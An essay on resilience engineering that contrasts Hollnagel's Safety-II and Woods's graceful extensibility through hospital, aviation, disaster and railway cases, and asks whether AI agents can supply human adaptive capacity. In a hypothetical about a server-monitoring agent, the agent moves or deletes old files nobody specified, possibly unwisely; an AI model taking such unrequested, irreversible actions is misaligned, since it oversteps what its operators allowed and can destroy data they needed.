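# Resilience engineering on human adaptability, and whether AI agents can supply it

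## Two explanations of why complex work usually succeeds

Resilience engineering is a branch of safety research that studies how organisations and teams keep working when something surprises them. Its researchers have studied aviation, nuclear power, hospitals, space missions and the teams that run large computer services. They hold that complex work succeeds mainly because the people doing it keep adjusting to conditions nobody planned for. An older and more familiar explanation is that it succeeds because of good design and good procedures, and that departing from them is dangerous. The choice between the two matters in practice now that organisations have begun to give parts of such work to AI agents.

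A case from a hospital ward shows where the two explanations differ. For *I know I shouldn't but …* (2025), Debono, Greenfield and colleagues observed nurses across 91 shifts in two Australian hospitals that keep medication records on computers, many of them on trolleys. The written procedure required the nurse to wheel the computer to the bedside and check there that she had the right patient, medication, dose, route and time. One nurse left the trolley at the door because her patient was infectious, and a trolley that goes from room to room can spread antibiotic-resistant bacteria. She explained that you have to weigh up the risks.

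Her choice also created a risk, since a nurse at the bedside cannot read a record left in the corridor. Nurses on these wards knew this and compensated in several ways. Some wrote the names of the medicines on paper or labelled the cups with the patient's details. Others printed the record, used it inside the room and threw it away there. Sometimes a colleague stood at the door and read the record aloud while the nurse prepared and gave the drug. Not every departure that Debono and colleagues recorded looks so thoughtful. Nurses also marked late medicines as "delayed" in the system, which removed the overdue warning from the screen.

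Departures of this kind are common. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (van der Veen et al., 2020) drew on disguised observation of nurses in four Dutch hospitals where staff scan barcodes before giving a drug. Nurses used at least one workaround in 62.7% of almost 6,000 administrations, according to Patient Safety Solutions, a website that publishes columns on hospital safety. The figure does not show how many of these workarounds helped the patient, and the Dutch researchers regarded workarounds as a possible threat to medication safety.

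### The vocabulary

Most of the terms in this debate come from Erik Hollnagel, a Danish safety researcher. *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015) set them out for health care, two years after the air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL published a version for aviation.

*Work-as-imagined* is the work as procedures and managers describe it. *Work-as-done* is the work as people carry it out with the staff, time and equipment they have that day. The trolley is at the bedside in work-as-imagined and at the door in work-as-done.

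*Performance variability* means differences in how the same work is done from one occasion to the next. An *adjustment* is a change that someone makes because of what they see in the situation. Hollnagel and colleagues often mention the two together, but they are worth distinguishing because adjustments are only one source of variability. A tired nurse misreading a label is also variability, but it doesn't help keep the ward safe. Even a sensible adjustment is approximate, because the person making it is short of time or information, but it is usually good enough.

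Hollnagel calls the view that safety means as few things as possible going wrong *Safety-I*. On this view, a bad outcome happens because some part or person failed, and safety work consists of finding that cause and either removing it or adding a barrier against it. People are seen mainly as a hazard because they are the most variable part of the system.

*Safety-II* is his name for the view that safety means as many things as possible going right under varying conditions. On this view, good and bad outcomes both come from everyday adjustments, which mostly work but occasionally combine badly, and people are the resource that makes the system flexible.

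Suppose a patient in an isolation room does get the wrong drug. A Safety-I investigator finds that the nurse skipped the bedside check, and recommends retraining or a computer that refuses to record a dose from the corridor. A Safety-II investigator asks how the ward managed on all the earlier days, when nurses left the trolley outside and the right patient got the right drug. If the answer is that a colleague read aloud at the door, the useful measure may be to make sure someone is free to stand there. A computer that enforces the bedside check would bring back the infection risk that nurses avoided by leaving the trolley outside.

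One reason to study ordinary days is that successes far outnumber failures. If work fails once in 10,000 times, an organisation that investigates only the failure learns nothing directly about the 9,999 times it went right. Actual failure rates vary enormously. Hollnagel and colleagues put failures in hospital care at between a few percent and 10 percent of patients, depending on how they are counted, while EUROCONTROL's *From Safety-I to Safety-II* gives the chance of being in a fatal accident on a commercial flight as 1.4 in ten million. Hollnagel and colleagues expect the need for adjustment to be small in well-engineered fields such as aviation and manufacturing, and large in an emergency department, which cannot put off its patients until conditions improve. They also present the two views as complementary and would keep many existing safety methods.

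### Where resilience engineering came from

Resilience engineering grew out of dissatisfaction with how organisations explained accidents. Investigators know the outcome, so they can work backwards to the moment when somebody departed from procedure, and it is then convenient to stop at "human error". But people in the same job may have done the same thing many times without harm, so the label does little to explain why it ended badly that day. In *Prologue*, the opening chapter of the field's first book, Woods and Hollnagel complained that hindsight had dominated efforts to improve safety, in both research and practice.

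David Woods, an American researcher who had spent decades studying high-risk work, helped found the field in the early 2000s in response to several NASA accidents. These included the loss of the Space Shuttle Columbia, and Woods advised the investigation into it, according to the introduction to Increment's interview with him, *Dr. David D. Woods* (2021). In October 2004 fourteen researchers met in Söderköping, Sweden, for a first symposium. Hollnagel, Woods and Leveson, whose views have since diverged, edited the book that followed, *Resilience Engineering* (2006). *Resilience Engineering* attributes failure to the adaptations that people must make to cope with a complex world, rather than to breakdown or malfunction. People and organisations have to keep adjusting, and because their time and resources are finite, they never adjust perfectly.

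Nancy Leveson, the third editor, is a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and one of the sharpest critics of what Hollnagel went on to build. In *Safety III* (2020), she called Safety-I a strawman that resembled nothing she had seen in 40 years of practice, and Safety-II "a giant step backward". In *Safety-III* (2026), she maintains that hardly anyone practises either. "Safety-I" is a label that one side of this argument gave the other, so it is not a neutral description of how safety engineers think. Leveson also wants flexibility, but she wants engineers to design it into the whole system instead of relying on the operator to supply it.

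### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of its own actions, observing the result of each. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, describe a repeating cycle in which the agent plans how to make progress, acts with the tools it has, and observes the outcome. A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text, does the planning. Software around the model turns its output into actions, such as running a command or opening a file, and feeds the results back in. A system that passes a document through a fixed series of steps is not an agent, even if a language model does one of the steps, because it has no such cycle.

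Chess engines and rule-based automation also have this cycle, as Reid and colleagues point out, but each works in a narrow field. The newer agents differ because a general-purpose model picks the next step.

A conventional program that monitors a web server restarts it whenever it stops responding. If the restart fails, the program can do only what its programmer specified for that case, which may be to alert an engineer. An AI agent with the same job can read the error log, find that the disk is full, move some old files elsewhere and test the server again. If the server is still down, the agent can try something else. Nobody specified these steps in advance, and there is no guarantee that they are wise, since the old files may have been there for a reason. Language-model agents are also unreliable in ways that people are not. They invent answers, lose track of long tasks, and can behave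 differently after a small change in the wording of an instruction.

How freely an agent can choose its own steps depends on the organisation that deploys it. In mid-2026 Reid and colleagues found that companies commonly gave agents fairly wide freedom in internal work such as programming, where a person or a test can check the result. Agents that dealt with customers usually had a narrow job and strict limits, such as answering queries from a handbook and refusing when the handbook had no answer. These limits keep an agent under control but also make it less able to adapt when solving problems. For present purposes, an agent that may only follow the handbook is close to the older kind of automation, even if its model is capable of more.

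Hollnagel and colleagues wrote in 2015 that technology can run on its own only while its environment is completely specified and nothing varies unexpectedly. Real workplaces do not meet that condition, so people have to adjust to the variation. They quoted Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that a designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves the operator the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. Both points apply to the program that can only restart the server, but it is much less clear whether they apply to the agent that reads the log, because it can at least attempt tasks for which no designer wrote a rule.

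### Foreseen disturbances and surprises

A *foreseen disturbance* is a fault or change of a kind that designers or trainers prepared for. It can be rare or severe. A major storm may injure many people at once and cut off roads and power, but a hospital usually has warning. Its managers can call in staff and have the generators checked because someone planned the response long before.

A *surprise* is an event outside what designers, trainers and procedures prepared for. Woods gave Increment an example from the first months of COVID-19. Existing guidelines told doctors to respond aggressively when the oxygen in a patient's blood fell too low. With the new disease, doctors had to learn that this could be an over-response, and they were unsure whether to put patients on a ventilator quickly or wait. Staff knew how to follow the guidelines, but the guidelines did not fit the disease. Doctors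 formed an informal network, compared what they were seeing and revised their treatment as they went.

A single event can involve both. In 2015 Hollnagel and colleagues listed a pandemic, along with the hurricane, as an event for which the appropriate responses are known and preparations can begin early. That was reasonable for much of what a pandemic demands, such as extra hospital beds and protective equipment. But hospitals could not specify in advance how the lungs of patients with an unknown disease would respond to treatment.

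Woods uses *robustness* to mean the ability to withstand known risks, and *resilience* to mean the ability to stretch performance to meet a challenge that nobody yet understands. An organisation can be robust without being very resilient. Preparation helps with both, but it takes different forms. NASA's Mission Control rehearsed faults constantly in the Apollo years, and in Woods's account the particular fault hardly mattered, because the controllers were practising how to work together on a problem they had not anticipated.

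The case of the nurse at the isolation room is more like the storm than the new disease. Infectious patients and medication checks are both routine, and she made a small, familiar adjustment when the procedure for infectious patients got in the way of a medication check. Thousands of adjustments like hers would show that people keep everyday work going, but not that the same people could cope with a disease no one had seen before. Similarly, an agent may recover from every fault on a list that its developers drew up, but that wouldn't show what it would do about a fault none of them had imagined.

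In either situation, people bring *adaptive capacity*, the ability, held in reserve before anyone needs it, to change how work is done when conditions change. It is easy to overlook because it produces nothing a manager could count when work is going normally. If the older explanation of safe work is right, replacing variable people with more consistent machines should generally make work safer. If resilience engineers are right, the same replacement could remove the capacity that was keeping work safe, and the loss might stay hidden until something goes wrong. Both predictions assume that machines do only what their designers foresaw, which may not be true of AI agents. It is therefore an open question whether agents that take over people's work remove its adaptive capacity or bring their own.

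## Safety-II: people's adjustments are why things go right

Hollnagel's argument for Safety-II starts from the limits of written instructions. Hollnagel (2017) gave the example of emergency surgery on a broken hip, to which about 75 clinical guidelines and policies apply. No surgical team can consult 75 documents while the patient waits. Hollnagel and colleagues (2015) described the same problem in emergency departments, where a guideline on a common complaint such as headache or asthma can run to fifty pages or more. A doctor who read and applied every page for every patient would have almost no time to treat anyone.

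Shorter guidelines would help only a little, because much complex work is what Hollnagel calls *intractable*. People only partly understand how it functions, describing it takes a great many details, and it changes before anyone can finish describing it. Instructions for such work always have gaps, which the people doing it fill by adjusting to the staff, equipment and information they have, and to what their colleagues are doing or seem about to do. Hollnagel compares this to walking through a crowd, where people avoid bumping into each other by constantly adjusting to one another.

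People have limited time and information, so these adjustments are approximate, and one that has worked many times occasionally turns out badly. Hollnagel (2018), in *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, calls this the equivalence of successes and failures, meaning that both come from the same kind of adjustment and differ only in outcome. Patriarca (2020) quotes a similar remark Hollnagel made in 1983, that the mechanisms behind human error must also account for correct performance, which is the norm.

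When a task fails once in 10,000 attempts, a Safety-I investigator looks for what was different about that attempt. On Hollnagel's view, there may be little to find, because the person was doing roughly what people had done in the other 9,999. If he is right, a rule meant to prevent that failure by stopping people from adjusting also removes what produced the successes. In slides for a 2010 lecture, also titled *Resilience Engineering*, he noted that people are blamed for 80 to 90 percent of failures and asked whether they are also responsible for 80 to 90 percent of successes.

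### Two assumptions he rejects

One is that an investigator can understand a system by taking it apart. Hollnagel (2017), in *Health Care*, describes an Australian report that took this approach to mislabelled blood samples. About one sample in 2,000 contains blood from a different patient than the label says. The report sorted the causes under headings such as staff, equipment and culture, and made 40 recommendations. Hollnagel accepts that this kind of analysis has some success with machines. An engineer can take a faulty scanner apart and find the broken component. But in a hospital, the conditions that produced a bad outcome may have existed for only an hour. Hollnagel and colleagues give the examples of a nurse with a headache and two departments arguing over resources that day. These conditions have gone by the time anyone investigates, so the investigator has to infer them. Hollnagel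 and colleagues call such outcomes *emergent*, meaning that nobody could predict them from knowledge of the parts.

He also rejects *bimodality*, the assumption that each part of a system either works or has failed. This assumption fits a pump reasonably well, since a technician can replace it when it stops. But people do the same job better on some days than others, and they rarely stop functioning altogether. An investigator who records a nurse as a "failed component" has therefore described little of what the nurse was doing. Leveson addresses both points in her critique of Safety-II.

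### The trade-off between efficiency and thoroughness

Hollnagel says adjustments are approximate because of the *efficiency-thoroughness trade-off*. People have to divide limited time and effort between preparing an activity and carrying it out. Someone who prepares too thoroughly may run out of time to act, and someone who rushes may act on a wrong understanding of the situation. People lean towards thoroughness when safety is the main concern and towards efficiency when output is.

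Nurses in an intensive care unit in the English Midlands face this trade-off when they give drugs through a drip, as staff from the unit and outside safety specialists describe in *Using FRAM to explore sources of performance variability in intravenous infusion administration* (Furniss, Nelson and colleagues, 2020). A second nurse should check each drug before the infusion starts, but nurses are also supposed to stay with their own patients, so every check takes a nurse away from a very sick patient. The nurses decide case by case how thorough the check should be. A trainee giving a high-risk drug gets a methodical check of everything. An experienced nurse giving a low-risk drug may get a quick confirmation, sometimes after the infusion has already started. Either nurse can ask for a fuller check if something makes them uneasy, such as an unfamiliar drug or a colleague who looks stressed.

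Furniss and colleagues see the nurses' incomplete checks as a sensible response to two conflicting rules, though an auditor who counted only complete checks would record many violations on this unit. Their interpretation may well be right, but it depends heavily on the nurses' judgement of which drugs are low-risk, and the study did not measure how often that judgement was wrong.

### Four abilities

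If people must adjust with too little time, an organisation can at least put them in a better position to do it. Hollnagel names four abilities that this requires: to respond, to monitor, to learn and to anticipate. He turns each into questions that an organisation can ask about itself:

- *Respond*: for which events do we have a response ready, and what resources do we hold for it?
- *Monitor*: which indicators do we watch, do they warn us early or only confirm what has happened, and how long do we take to interpret them?
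- *Learn*: do we learn from successes as well as failures, and all the time or only after an incident?
- *Anticipate*: how far ahead do we look, and which risks are we willing to take?

One small act can involve several of these abilities. In an intensive care unit, a nurse may see that an infusion is about to run out while the doctor who should renew the order is busy elsewhere. The nurse continues the infusion, expecting the order to follow, and then makes sure it does. Nurses also learn how to schedule drugs when the patient's lines can't carry them all at once, for instance by running the short infusions first.

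The ability to respond is the hardest to assess from a questionnaire. Hollnagel includes a hospital department's version, in which staff rate whether they have a list of "everyday and unexpected" events for which they practise action plans. An event with a practised plan has been foreseen, however rare it is, so a department could score well on this item and still not know what its staff would do in an event nobody had foreseen.

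### How small variations combine: Comair flight 5191

Hollnagel uses the idea of *functional resonance* to explain how everyday adjustments, which are mostly harmless, occasionally lead to disaster. In physics, a series of small pushes at the right frequency can make a structure swing violently. Similarly, small variations in several activities can coincide and reinforce each other until the result is large, although none of them would have attracted attention alone. The variations can also cancel out, which Hollnagel calls damping.

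The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) is a way to trace these combinations. The analyst first lists the *functions*, the things that people, organisations or machines do to get a result, such as "taxi to runway". Each function has an output and up to five aspects through which other functions' outputs affect it: the input that starts it, the preconditions that must hold, the resources it uses, the controls that guide it, and its timing. The analyst then asks how each output might vary. It might come early, late or never, and it might be precise, acceptable, or too imprecise to use without further checking. An imprecise output takes up the next person's time and attention, while a precise one can steady the functions that depend on it. Finally, the analyst looks for places where variations could build up and decides how to monitor or dampen them.

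Hollnagel, Pruchnicki and colleagues (2008), in *Analysis of Comair flight 5191 with the Functional Resonance Accident Model*, applied an early version of the method to a crash at Lexington, Kentucky. On 27 August 2006, a regional jet tried to take off from runway 26, a short runway for private aircraft, instead of the longer runway 22. It hit an earth bank and trees, and 49 of the 50 people on board died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents in the United States, concluded that the probable cause was that the pilots failed to use the available cues to work out where they were and check that they were on the right runway. It also cited the pilots' conversation during the taxi and the federal aviation regulator's failure to require a specific clearance for each runway crossing.

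Hollnagel and colleagues began with an earlier function, the pilots' review of weather and airport data. Construction had closed part of a taxiway and changed the pilots' usual route. A notice about the closure was missing from the flight papers that the airline gave the crew, and also from the controller's recorded broadcast, which should have included it. The review's output was therefore incomplete before the aircraft moved.

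Taxiing to the runway depended on that output and on the crew's chart, which labelled one taxiway A4 although the sign on the ground read A6. This mismatch would have made it hard for the crew to notice that they weren't where they thought they were. One controller was handling all the airport's air traffic that morning, and he cleared the flight to runway 22 without realising that the notice was missing from the broadcast.

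The first officer had his head down for much of the taxi, working through a checklist that was longer than usual because this was the first flight of the day. The captain had told him to finish it at his leisure. They chatted for about 40 seconds as they taxied through several turns. When they reached the line before runway 26, the first officer spent about ten seconds on an announcement to the passengers. He could not see the red sign for runway 26 from his seat, and apparently assumed that the captain had brought them to the right place. At 06:05 the crew reported that they were ready for takeoff.

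In FRAM terms, the missing notice was variation in a precondition for taxiing, the outdated chart was variation in a resource, and the conversation weakened a control. Each made it slightly less likely that someone would catch the mistake. The Safety Board mainly recommended making crews follow procedures and giving them better information. Hollnagel and colleagues objected that the Board had not considered how to manage the sources of the variation.

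Their account is a much better explanation than "crew failure" of why two trained pilots lined up on the wrong runway, but it is weaker support for Safety-II as a whole. The controller was required to broadcast the notice but didn't, and the sign did not match the chart. These are ordinary failures that a Safety-I investigator could find and fix one by one. The authors also worked backwards from a known crash, and resilience engineers criticize other investigations for this kind of hindsight. Two of the four authors worked for the Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union with an interest in spreading the blame beyond the pilots.

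Damping is easier to see in the intensive care unit, where one adjustment creates a small risk and staff make others to offset it. In an emergency, a doctor may order a drug aloud because there is no time to write a prescription. The patient gets the drug sooner, but the nurse has no written dose to check against. For high-risk drugs, two nurses therefore listen to the order, and afterwards a nurse has to make sure that the doctor writes it down.

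These examples also show that Hollnagel's rejection of taking systems apart is narrower than it sounds. Furniss and colleagues say that FRAM decomposes a system into functions, and they listed 38 for giving drugs by drip. FRAM doesn't assume that the parts stand in a fixed order, each causing the next. FRAM is also mostly qualitative. Hollnagel acknowledges that there is no generally accepted way to quantify variability, so an analyst can describe how variations might reinforce each other but can't calculate how likely that is.

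### Three claims that need separating

On one slide, Hollnagel describes performance variability as inevitable, ubiquitous and necessary, and as the reason everyday work is safe and effective. This description combines at least three claims, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

Variability in intractable work is inevitable almost by definition, because if nobody can fully specify the work, people will do it somewhat differently each time. Observation is needed only to find out which work is intractable and how much it varies, and the white papers do not settle this even for flying. Hollnagel and colleagues called air traffic management intractable in 2013, but in 2015 listed aviation among the tractable, well-engineered systems. The two statements may be compatible, since managing traffic across a continent is a different job from flying one aircraft, but anyone who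 applies the argument to a new kind of work has to decide whether that work is intractable.

Only some variability is useful. If we counted only helpful changes as adjustments, adjustments would be useful by definition, and we would learn nothing about a real ward. The intensive care unit has examples of both useful and unhelpful variability. A nurse who uses a drip site in poor condition because a vital drug can't wait accepts a risk of infection in exchange for a benefit that may be much larger. But the same hospital also removed variability on purpose by buying high-risk infusions ready-made, so that the contents of each bag or syringe are consistent and nurses have less to prepare. Furniss and colleagues describe this as an improvement, which does not fit well with the white papers' statement that limiting variability to achieve safety will inevitably harm the good outcomes too. It is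 more defensible to say that limiting variability is harmful where people are using it to cope with something.

The claim that matters most for replacing people is that human adjustment is the main source of successful recovery when work goes off course. The picture of 9,999 successes does not establish this empirical claim, because it does not show how much each cause contributed. A task can succeed because someone noticed and corrected a problem, because a machine blocked the error, because there was enough slack to absorb it, or because nothing went wrong that day. For example, the infusion pumps in the intensive care unit have built-in dose limits, and a dose the pump blocked would also count as a success.

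The accident figures in the 2013 white paper don't establish that people's adjustments keep aviation safe. The paper reports that airlines carried nearly 3 billion passengers on 37.5 million flights in 2012 with 75 accidents, or about one for every 500,000 flights. It attributes this record to the ability of pilots, controllers and engineers to adjust their work to the conditions, but reliable engines and good procedures would also produce a record like that. And if aviation needs as little adjustment as the 2015 paper predicts, it is one of the safest industries in the argument and also one where people's adjustments should matter least.

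In *Health Care*, Hollnagel says that the number of times something went well is usually unknown, and that current safety management has taught us almost nothing about why it did. He sees this as a reason to study success, but it is equally a reason not to be confident yet about what the study will find. To test whether people's adjustments are why things go right, researchers would have to record how often work goes off course and what brings it back, as some have done by counting pilots' interventions.

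### Why random variation is not adjustment

Hollnagel distinguishes three sources of variability in an activity. Some comes from inside the person or machine, for example from fatigue or the time of day. Some comes from the surroundings, for example from short staffing or pressure from colleagues. The rest comes from earlier activities whose results arrived late or incomplete.

To tell random variation from adjustment, an observer can first keep the situation the same and see whether the behaviour still varies, which would indicate random variation. The observer can then change the situation and see whether the behaviour changes to suit it, which would indicate adjustment.

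The distinction matters for AI agents because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can give different answers to the same instruction. Consider again the agent that finds a server's disk full of old files. Suppose engineers run it ten times on identical copies of the server, and it moves the files to another disk seven times and deletes them three times. Nothing about the server explains the difference, so the agent is variable but has not adapted to anything. If it instead checks whether another program still uses the files, and deletes them only if none does, it is adjusting in Hollnagel's sense, even if it always does the same thing on identical servers.

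Random variation is occasionally useful. If an agent's first repair fails and it can test the result, another attempt may happen to work. But the value then comes from the test, which lets the agent identify the attempt to keep. Without a test, more variation mostly adds ways for the repair to go wrong.

Variation without a reason is also hard for colleagues to deal with, because they can't anticipate it. Hollnagel chose the term *functional* resonance over *stochastic* (random) resonance because people respond to situations with some regularity. In a stable workplace, their adjustments come to match each other over time. For example, a doctor who gives an order aloud can expect the nurse to ask for the written version later.

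FRAM's default assumption that technology is stable and people are highly variable would also mislead an analyst here. It suits an infusion pump, but there is plenty of reason to expect a language-model agent to vary. The analyst would have to ask whether something in the situation prompted each variation.

### Keeping Safety-I

In their white papers, Hollnagel and colleagues recommend combining Safety-II with Safety-I. They explain that most adverse events are still relatively simple, or can be treated as simple without serious consequences, so familiar methods are good enough for them. Safety-II is meant for the growing number of cases where those methods do not work. Organisations adopting it would begin to study frequent events as well as severe ones, and give staff time to reflect and compare experiences. They would also stay alert to the possibility of failure, because shortcuts can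 accumulate when nobody is watching the work as a whole.

This is more moderate than some of the theory behind it. The same authors write that safety cannot be managed by imposing constraints on normal work, but if that were true, it would be hard to see why a ward should keep dose limits on its pumps. Combining constraints with adjustment makes more sense if each suits different hazards. A limit that stops a tenfold overdose guards against a known mistake and rarely gets in anyone's way. A rule requiring a written prescription before anyone starts a drug also guards against a known mistake, but it could delay urgent treatment. The white papers offer no general method for telling these cases apart in advance. They advise safety managers to leave their desks and watch how people do the work.

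## Woods: the capacity to stretch when surprised

Hollnagel's argument is mostly about ordinary days, when people fill gaps in their instructions with familiar adjustments. Woods asks what happens when those adjustments are no longer enough. His case for adaptability starts from the limits that every person, team and machine has, so it does not depend on how many of the 9,999 successes people were responsible for.

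The theory, which Woods set out in 2018, assumes that resources are always finite and that change never stops. People who design systems often ignore these assumptions. *There is no escape from the adaptive universe* (2020), a software engineer's post on the blog Surfing Complexity, concedes that both sound banal. Because resources are finite, an organisation can prepare for only some of what might happen. Conditions also keep changing, so something it hasn't prepared for will eventually happen, however sensibly it chose its preparations.

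Woods (2016) writes in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* that such an event is a surprise because it shows that people's understanding of the situation is wrong or incomplete, not because it is rare.

### Saturation and brittleness

Woods uses the word *unit* for anything that can adapt, from a single person to a whole organisation. A unit's *capacity for manoeuvre* is the range of responses open to it. Current demands use some of this capacity, and the rest remains for whatever comes next. *Saturation* occurs when current demands have used all of it. The *risk of saturation* depends on how much capacity remains relative to what present and coming demands will require, so a small reserve that is ample on a quiet night may be far too little before a storm.

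*Brittleness* is a sudden collapse of performance when events push a unit past the limits of what it can handle. *Graceful extensibility* is the opposite, the ability to meet surprises by finding new resources, responses, relationships or priorities that stretch performance past those limits.

Suppose a hospital's emergency team has ten staff, each of whom can treat one patient an hour. Seven patients normally arrive each hour, so the team has room for three more. A neighbouring team has eight staff but only enough work for four. Then a road accident raises arrivals at the emergency team to 13 an hour for three hours. On its own, the team falls behind by three patients an hour and has nine waiting after three hours. When arrivals drop back to seven, it needs another three hours to catch up.

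If the neighbouring team lends three people, the emergency team can treat 13 patients an hour and keep pace. But the borrowed staff need an hour to hand over their own work and find their way around. If the emergency team asks for help only when the surge begins, three patients are already waiting when the help arrives, and the enlarged team can't clear that queue until the surge ends. If it asks an hour earlier, when it first hears of the accident, no queue forms.

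The lending team now has five people for four patients an hour. Two extra patients an hour, which it could easily have absorbed before the loan, would now saturate it. The loan has therefore moved some of the risk from the borrowing team to the lending team, and whether that was wise depends on what happens next to both.

### Ten propositions

Woods derives ten propositions from his assumptions and calls them "proto-theorems". They fall into three groups.

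One group concerns managing the risk of saturation. Every unit has a limited range, and events outside it will occur, so every unit needs a way to extend its range as it approaches saturation. The emergency team did this by borrowing staff.

Another group concerns networks of units. No unit can have enough range to handle everything alone, so units have to coordinate, and what one unit does can raise or lower its neighbour's risk. Pressure on a unit also changes which trade-offs it makes. In *Resilience is a Verb*, Woods (2018) calls the willingness to lend resources *reciprocity*. A unit gives up some of its limited resources now and trusts that the other will help when the roles are reversed. Lending immediately leaves a unit with less for its own work, so a manager who judges a team only by its own output gives it a reason to refuse.

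The remaining propositions are about *outmanoeuvring constraints*, or working around limits that nobody can remove. Performing well far from saturation and performing well near it are different abilities, and improving one can weaken the other. No unit can see everything from its own position, so units have to compare what they see. Finally, units usually misjudge how much capacity they and their neighbours have, so they need to keep correcting their estimates.

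The example shows how the two abilities conflict. A manager who notices three spare staff on an ordinary day could cut the emergency team to seven. This would lower the cost per patient, but the first busy hour would saturate the team. Woods cites a more general finding by Carlson and Doyle (2000) that systems optimised for the disturbances their designers expected can be fragile when others occur.

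### The Formosa explosion

On the evening of 27 June 2015, cornstarch powder exploded at a party in a water park in New Taipei City, Taiwan, and injured 499 people. The injured had burns over 44% of their bodies on average, and within six hours they had reached 36 hospitals. In *Rethinking preparedness planning in disaster emergency care* (2021), Chuang, Woods and colleagues reconstructed the night at four of these hospitals from patient records and interviews with 34 people.

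The Tamsui branch of Mackay Memorial Hospital is about 20 minutes' drive from the park. Its emergency department already had 43 patients for 32 beds when the first burn patients arrived, 35 minutes after the explosion. At that point the staff had no clear news of what had happened. By 23:15 the department held 88 patients.

Staff rinsed and covered the less serious burns in the triage area, and opened meeting rooms and shower rooms where patients could cool their own burns. A doctor asked colleagues to put other jobs aside and help with breathing tubes, which 20 patients needed. A manager arrived 50 minutes after the first wave and started reorganising the crowded space. A young doctor from outside the emergency department realised burn ointment would run out and ordered more from suppliers.

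Taipei Hospital was smaller and had no burn specialists. It had never dealt with more than 15 casualties at once, and that night it received 30. But its vice president saw an early news report, and the hospital mobilised its surgeons before the patients arrived. The director of surgery took charge of the burn patients. The hospital's emergency department was over capacity for three hours, compared with five at Mackay Memorial. The early warning probably helped, though Taipei Hospital also received half as many burn patients and had almost an hour longer before the first arrived.

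Hospitals also lent each other capacity. Mackay Memorial transferred burn patients elsewhere, and two large medical centres accepted transfers from smaller hospitals, sometimes straight into intensive care, which they did not normally do.

Fifteen of the 499 people (3%) died. Chuang and colleagues call this death rate remarkable by international standards and see the improvised responses as the key to it, because the hospitals' emergency plans did not fully cover such an event. The study is good evidence that staff stretched well past their plans, but it does not estimate how many lives this saved. Other factors may also have kept the death rate low, including the patients' average age of 23 and the care they received afterwards.

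The plans also helped. Mackay Memorial had an alarm for calling staff to help in an emergency, and hospitals generally prepare for mass casualties. But the specifics were surprising, such as dozens of patients with severe burns arriving within a couple of hours, in one case at a hospital where nobody specialised in treating burns. The arithmetic of the two teams is also too simple here, because the capacity a borrowed surgeon adds depends on what is wrong with the patients.

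### Three ways adaptation breaks down

People can adapt energetically and still fail when demands grow and spread faster than their unit can respond, until it has nothing left to respond with. Woods calls this *decompensation*. Asking for staff only when the surge has begun is a mild example. Units protect themselves against decompensation by anticipating demand. In slides on city firefighting, Woods (2019) warns that by the time a commander is certain of needing more crews, it is too late to request them. Fire commanders therefore try to keep some crews in reserve.

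Groups can also *work at cross-purposes*, each responding sensibly to its own problem while making another group's problem worse. Fire crews may aim their hoses against each other from opposite sides of a fire, or make another crew's escape route unusable. Woods also cites hospitals that keep patients in the emergency department after deciding to admit them. A ward that accepts new patients slowly protects its staff from overload, but those patients still occupy emergency beds. Avoiding such conflicts requires people in different roles to synchronise what they do.

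An organisation may also *hold to an outdated approach* because it used to work. Woods's example is the loss of the Space Shuttle Columbia. NASA was under pressure to keep production going, and its managers discounted evidence that the shuttle programme was operating well outside its limits. An organisation can guard against this by revising its understanding of the situation as evidence comes in, before an accident forces it to.

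Giving people more freedom to improvise does not prevent all three. Strict pressure to follow the plan discourages the initiative people need when the plan no longer fits, but Woods also warns that undirected initiative leads groups to work at cross-purposes. His theory therefore gives only qualified support to improvisation.

### A test on the Dutch railways

In December 2012, years behind schedule, Dutch and Belgian railway operators began running a new high-speed train, the V250, between Amsterdam and Brussels. They withdrew every V250 less than six weeks later, after many faults and an incident in which ice caused a train to lose a base plate. In *Graceful extensibility in asset management*, Moerman, Schraagen and colleagues (2021) used this failure for what they called a first attempt to assess the theory empirically.

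They broke the ten propositions into 24 more specific patterns and found 21 of them in reports, videos and internal memos about the project. For example, the operators had bought the trains under a contract that made the supplier responsible for everything until delivery, which limited the operators' ability to notice problems early. The supplier did not share everything it knew about defects. The operators had also cancelled the existing train service when the new one started, so they had little to fall back on.

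The three patterns that Moerman and colleagues did not fully observe all concern capacity for manoeuvre, the theory's central quantity. Nobody in the project tracked it, which the researchers found understandable because there is no established way to measure it. The researchers also did not see people judging risk by comparing remaining capacity with future demands, and they found no evidence for a distinction between the capacity a unit uses far from saturation and the capacity it uses near saturation.

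The 21 matches are weaker support than they appear. Moerman and colleagues chose a project they knew had failed, one researcher did all the coding, and they did not compare the evidence with a rival theory. Several of the propositions would also be hard to contradict. The researchers treated poor coordination between the railway companies as consistent with the proposition that units need to coordinate, but good coordination in a successful project would presumably have been consistent with it too. The study shows that Woods's vocabulary can describe a complicated failure in useful detail, but not that the theory would have predicted the failure.

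A harder test would be to estimate the spare capacity of many organisations before anything went wrong, then see whether those with less collapsed more often. Without such a measure, the explanation could be circular. Woods defines brittleness as having too little graceful extensibility to manage the risk of saturation, so saying that an organisation collapsed because it lacked graceful extensibility explains little unless someone could have detected the lack beforehand. Woods points to mathematical demonstrations in flight-deck automation, which are encouraging but far from measuring a hospital's capacity.

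### Machines that act correctly in the wrong world

Woods has studied failures of automation since the 1980s, and his view of automation is largely a response to a promise he has heard many times. In *Releasing the Adaptive Power of Human Systems* (2015), he summarised that promise as "A little more technology will be enough, this time", and dated it to 1984. In *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy* (2021), he argued that automated systems are more brittle than the organisations using them realise, and that they would fail more often if people did not step in to compensate.

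Woods traces the underlying problem to the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning about *literal-minded* machines. Such a machine has a model of the world, meaning the assumptions built into how it works, but it cannot detect whether that model matches the world it is in. It may therefore act correctly for the situation its model describes when the actual situation is different.

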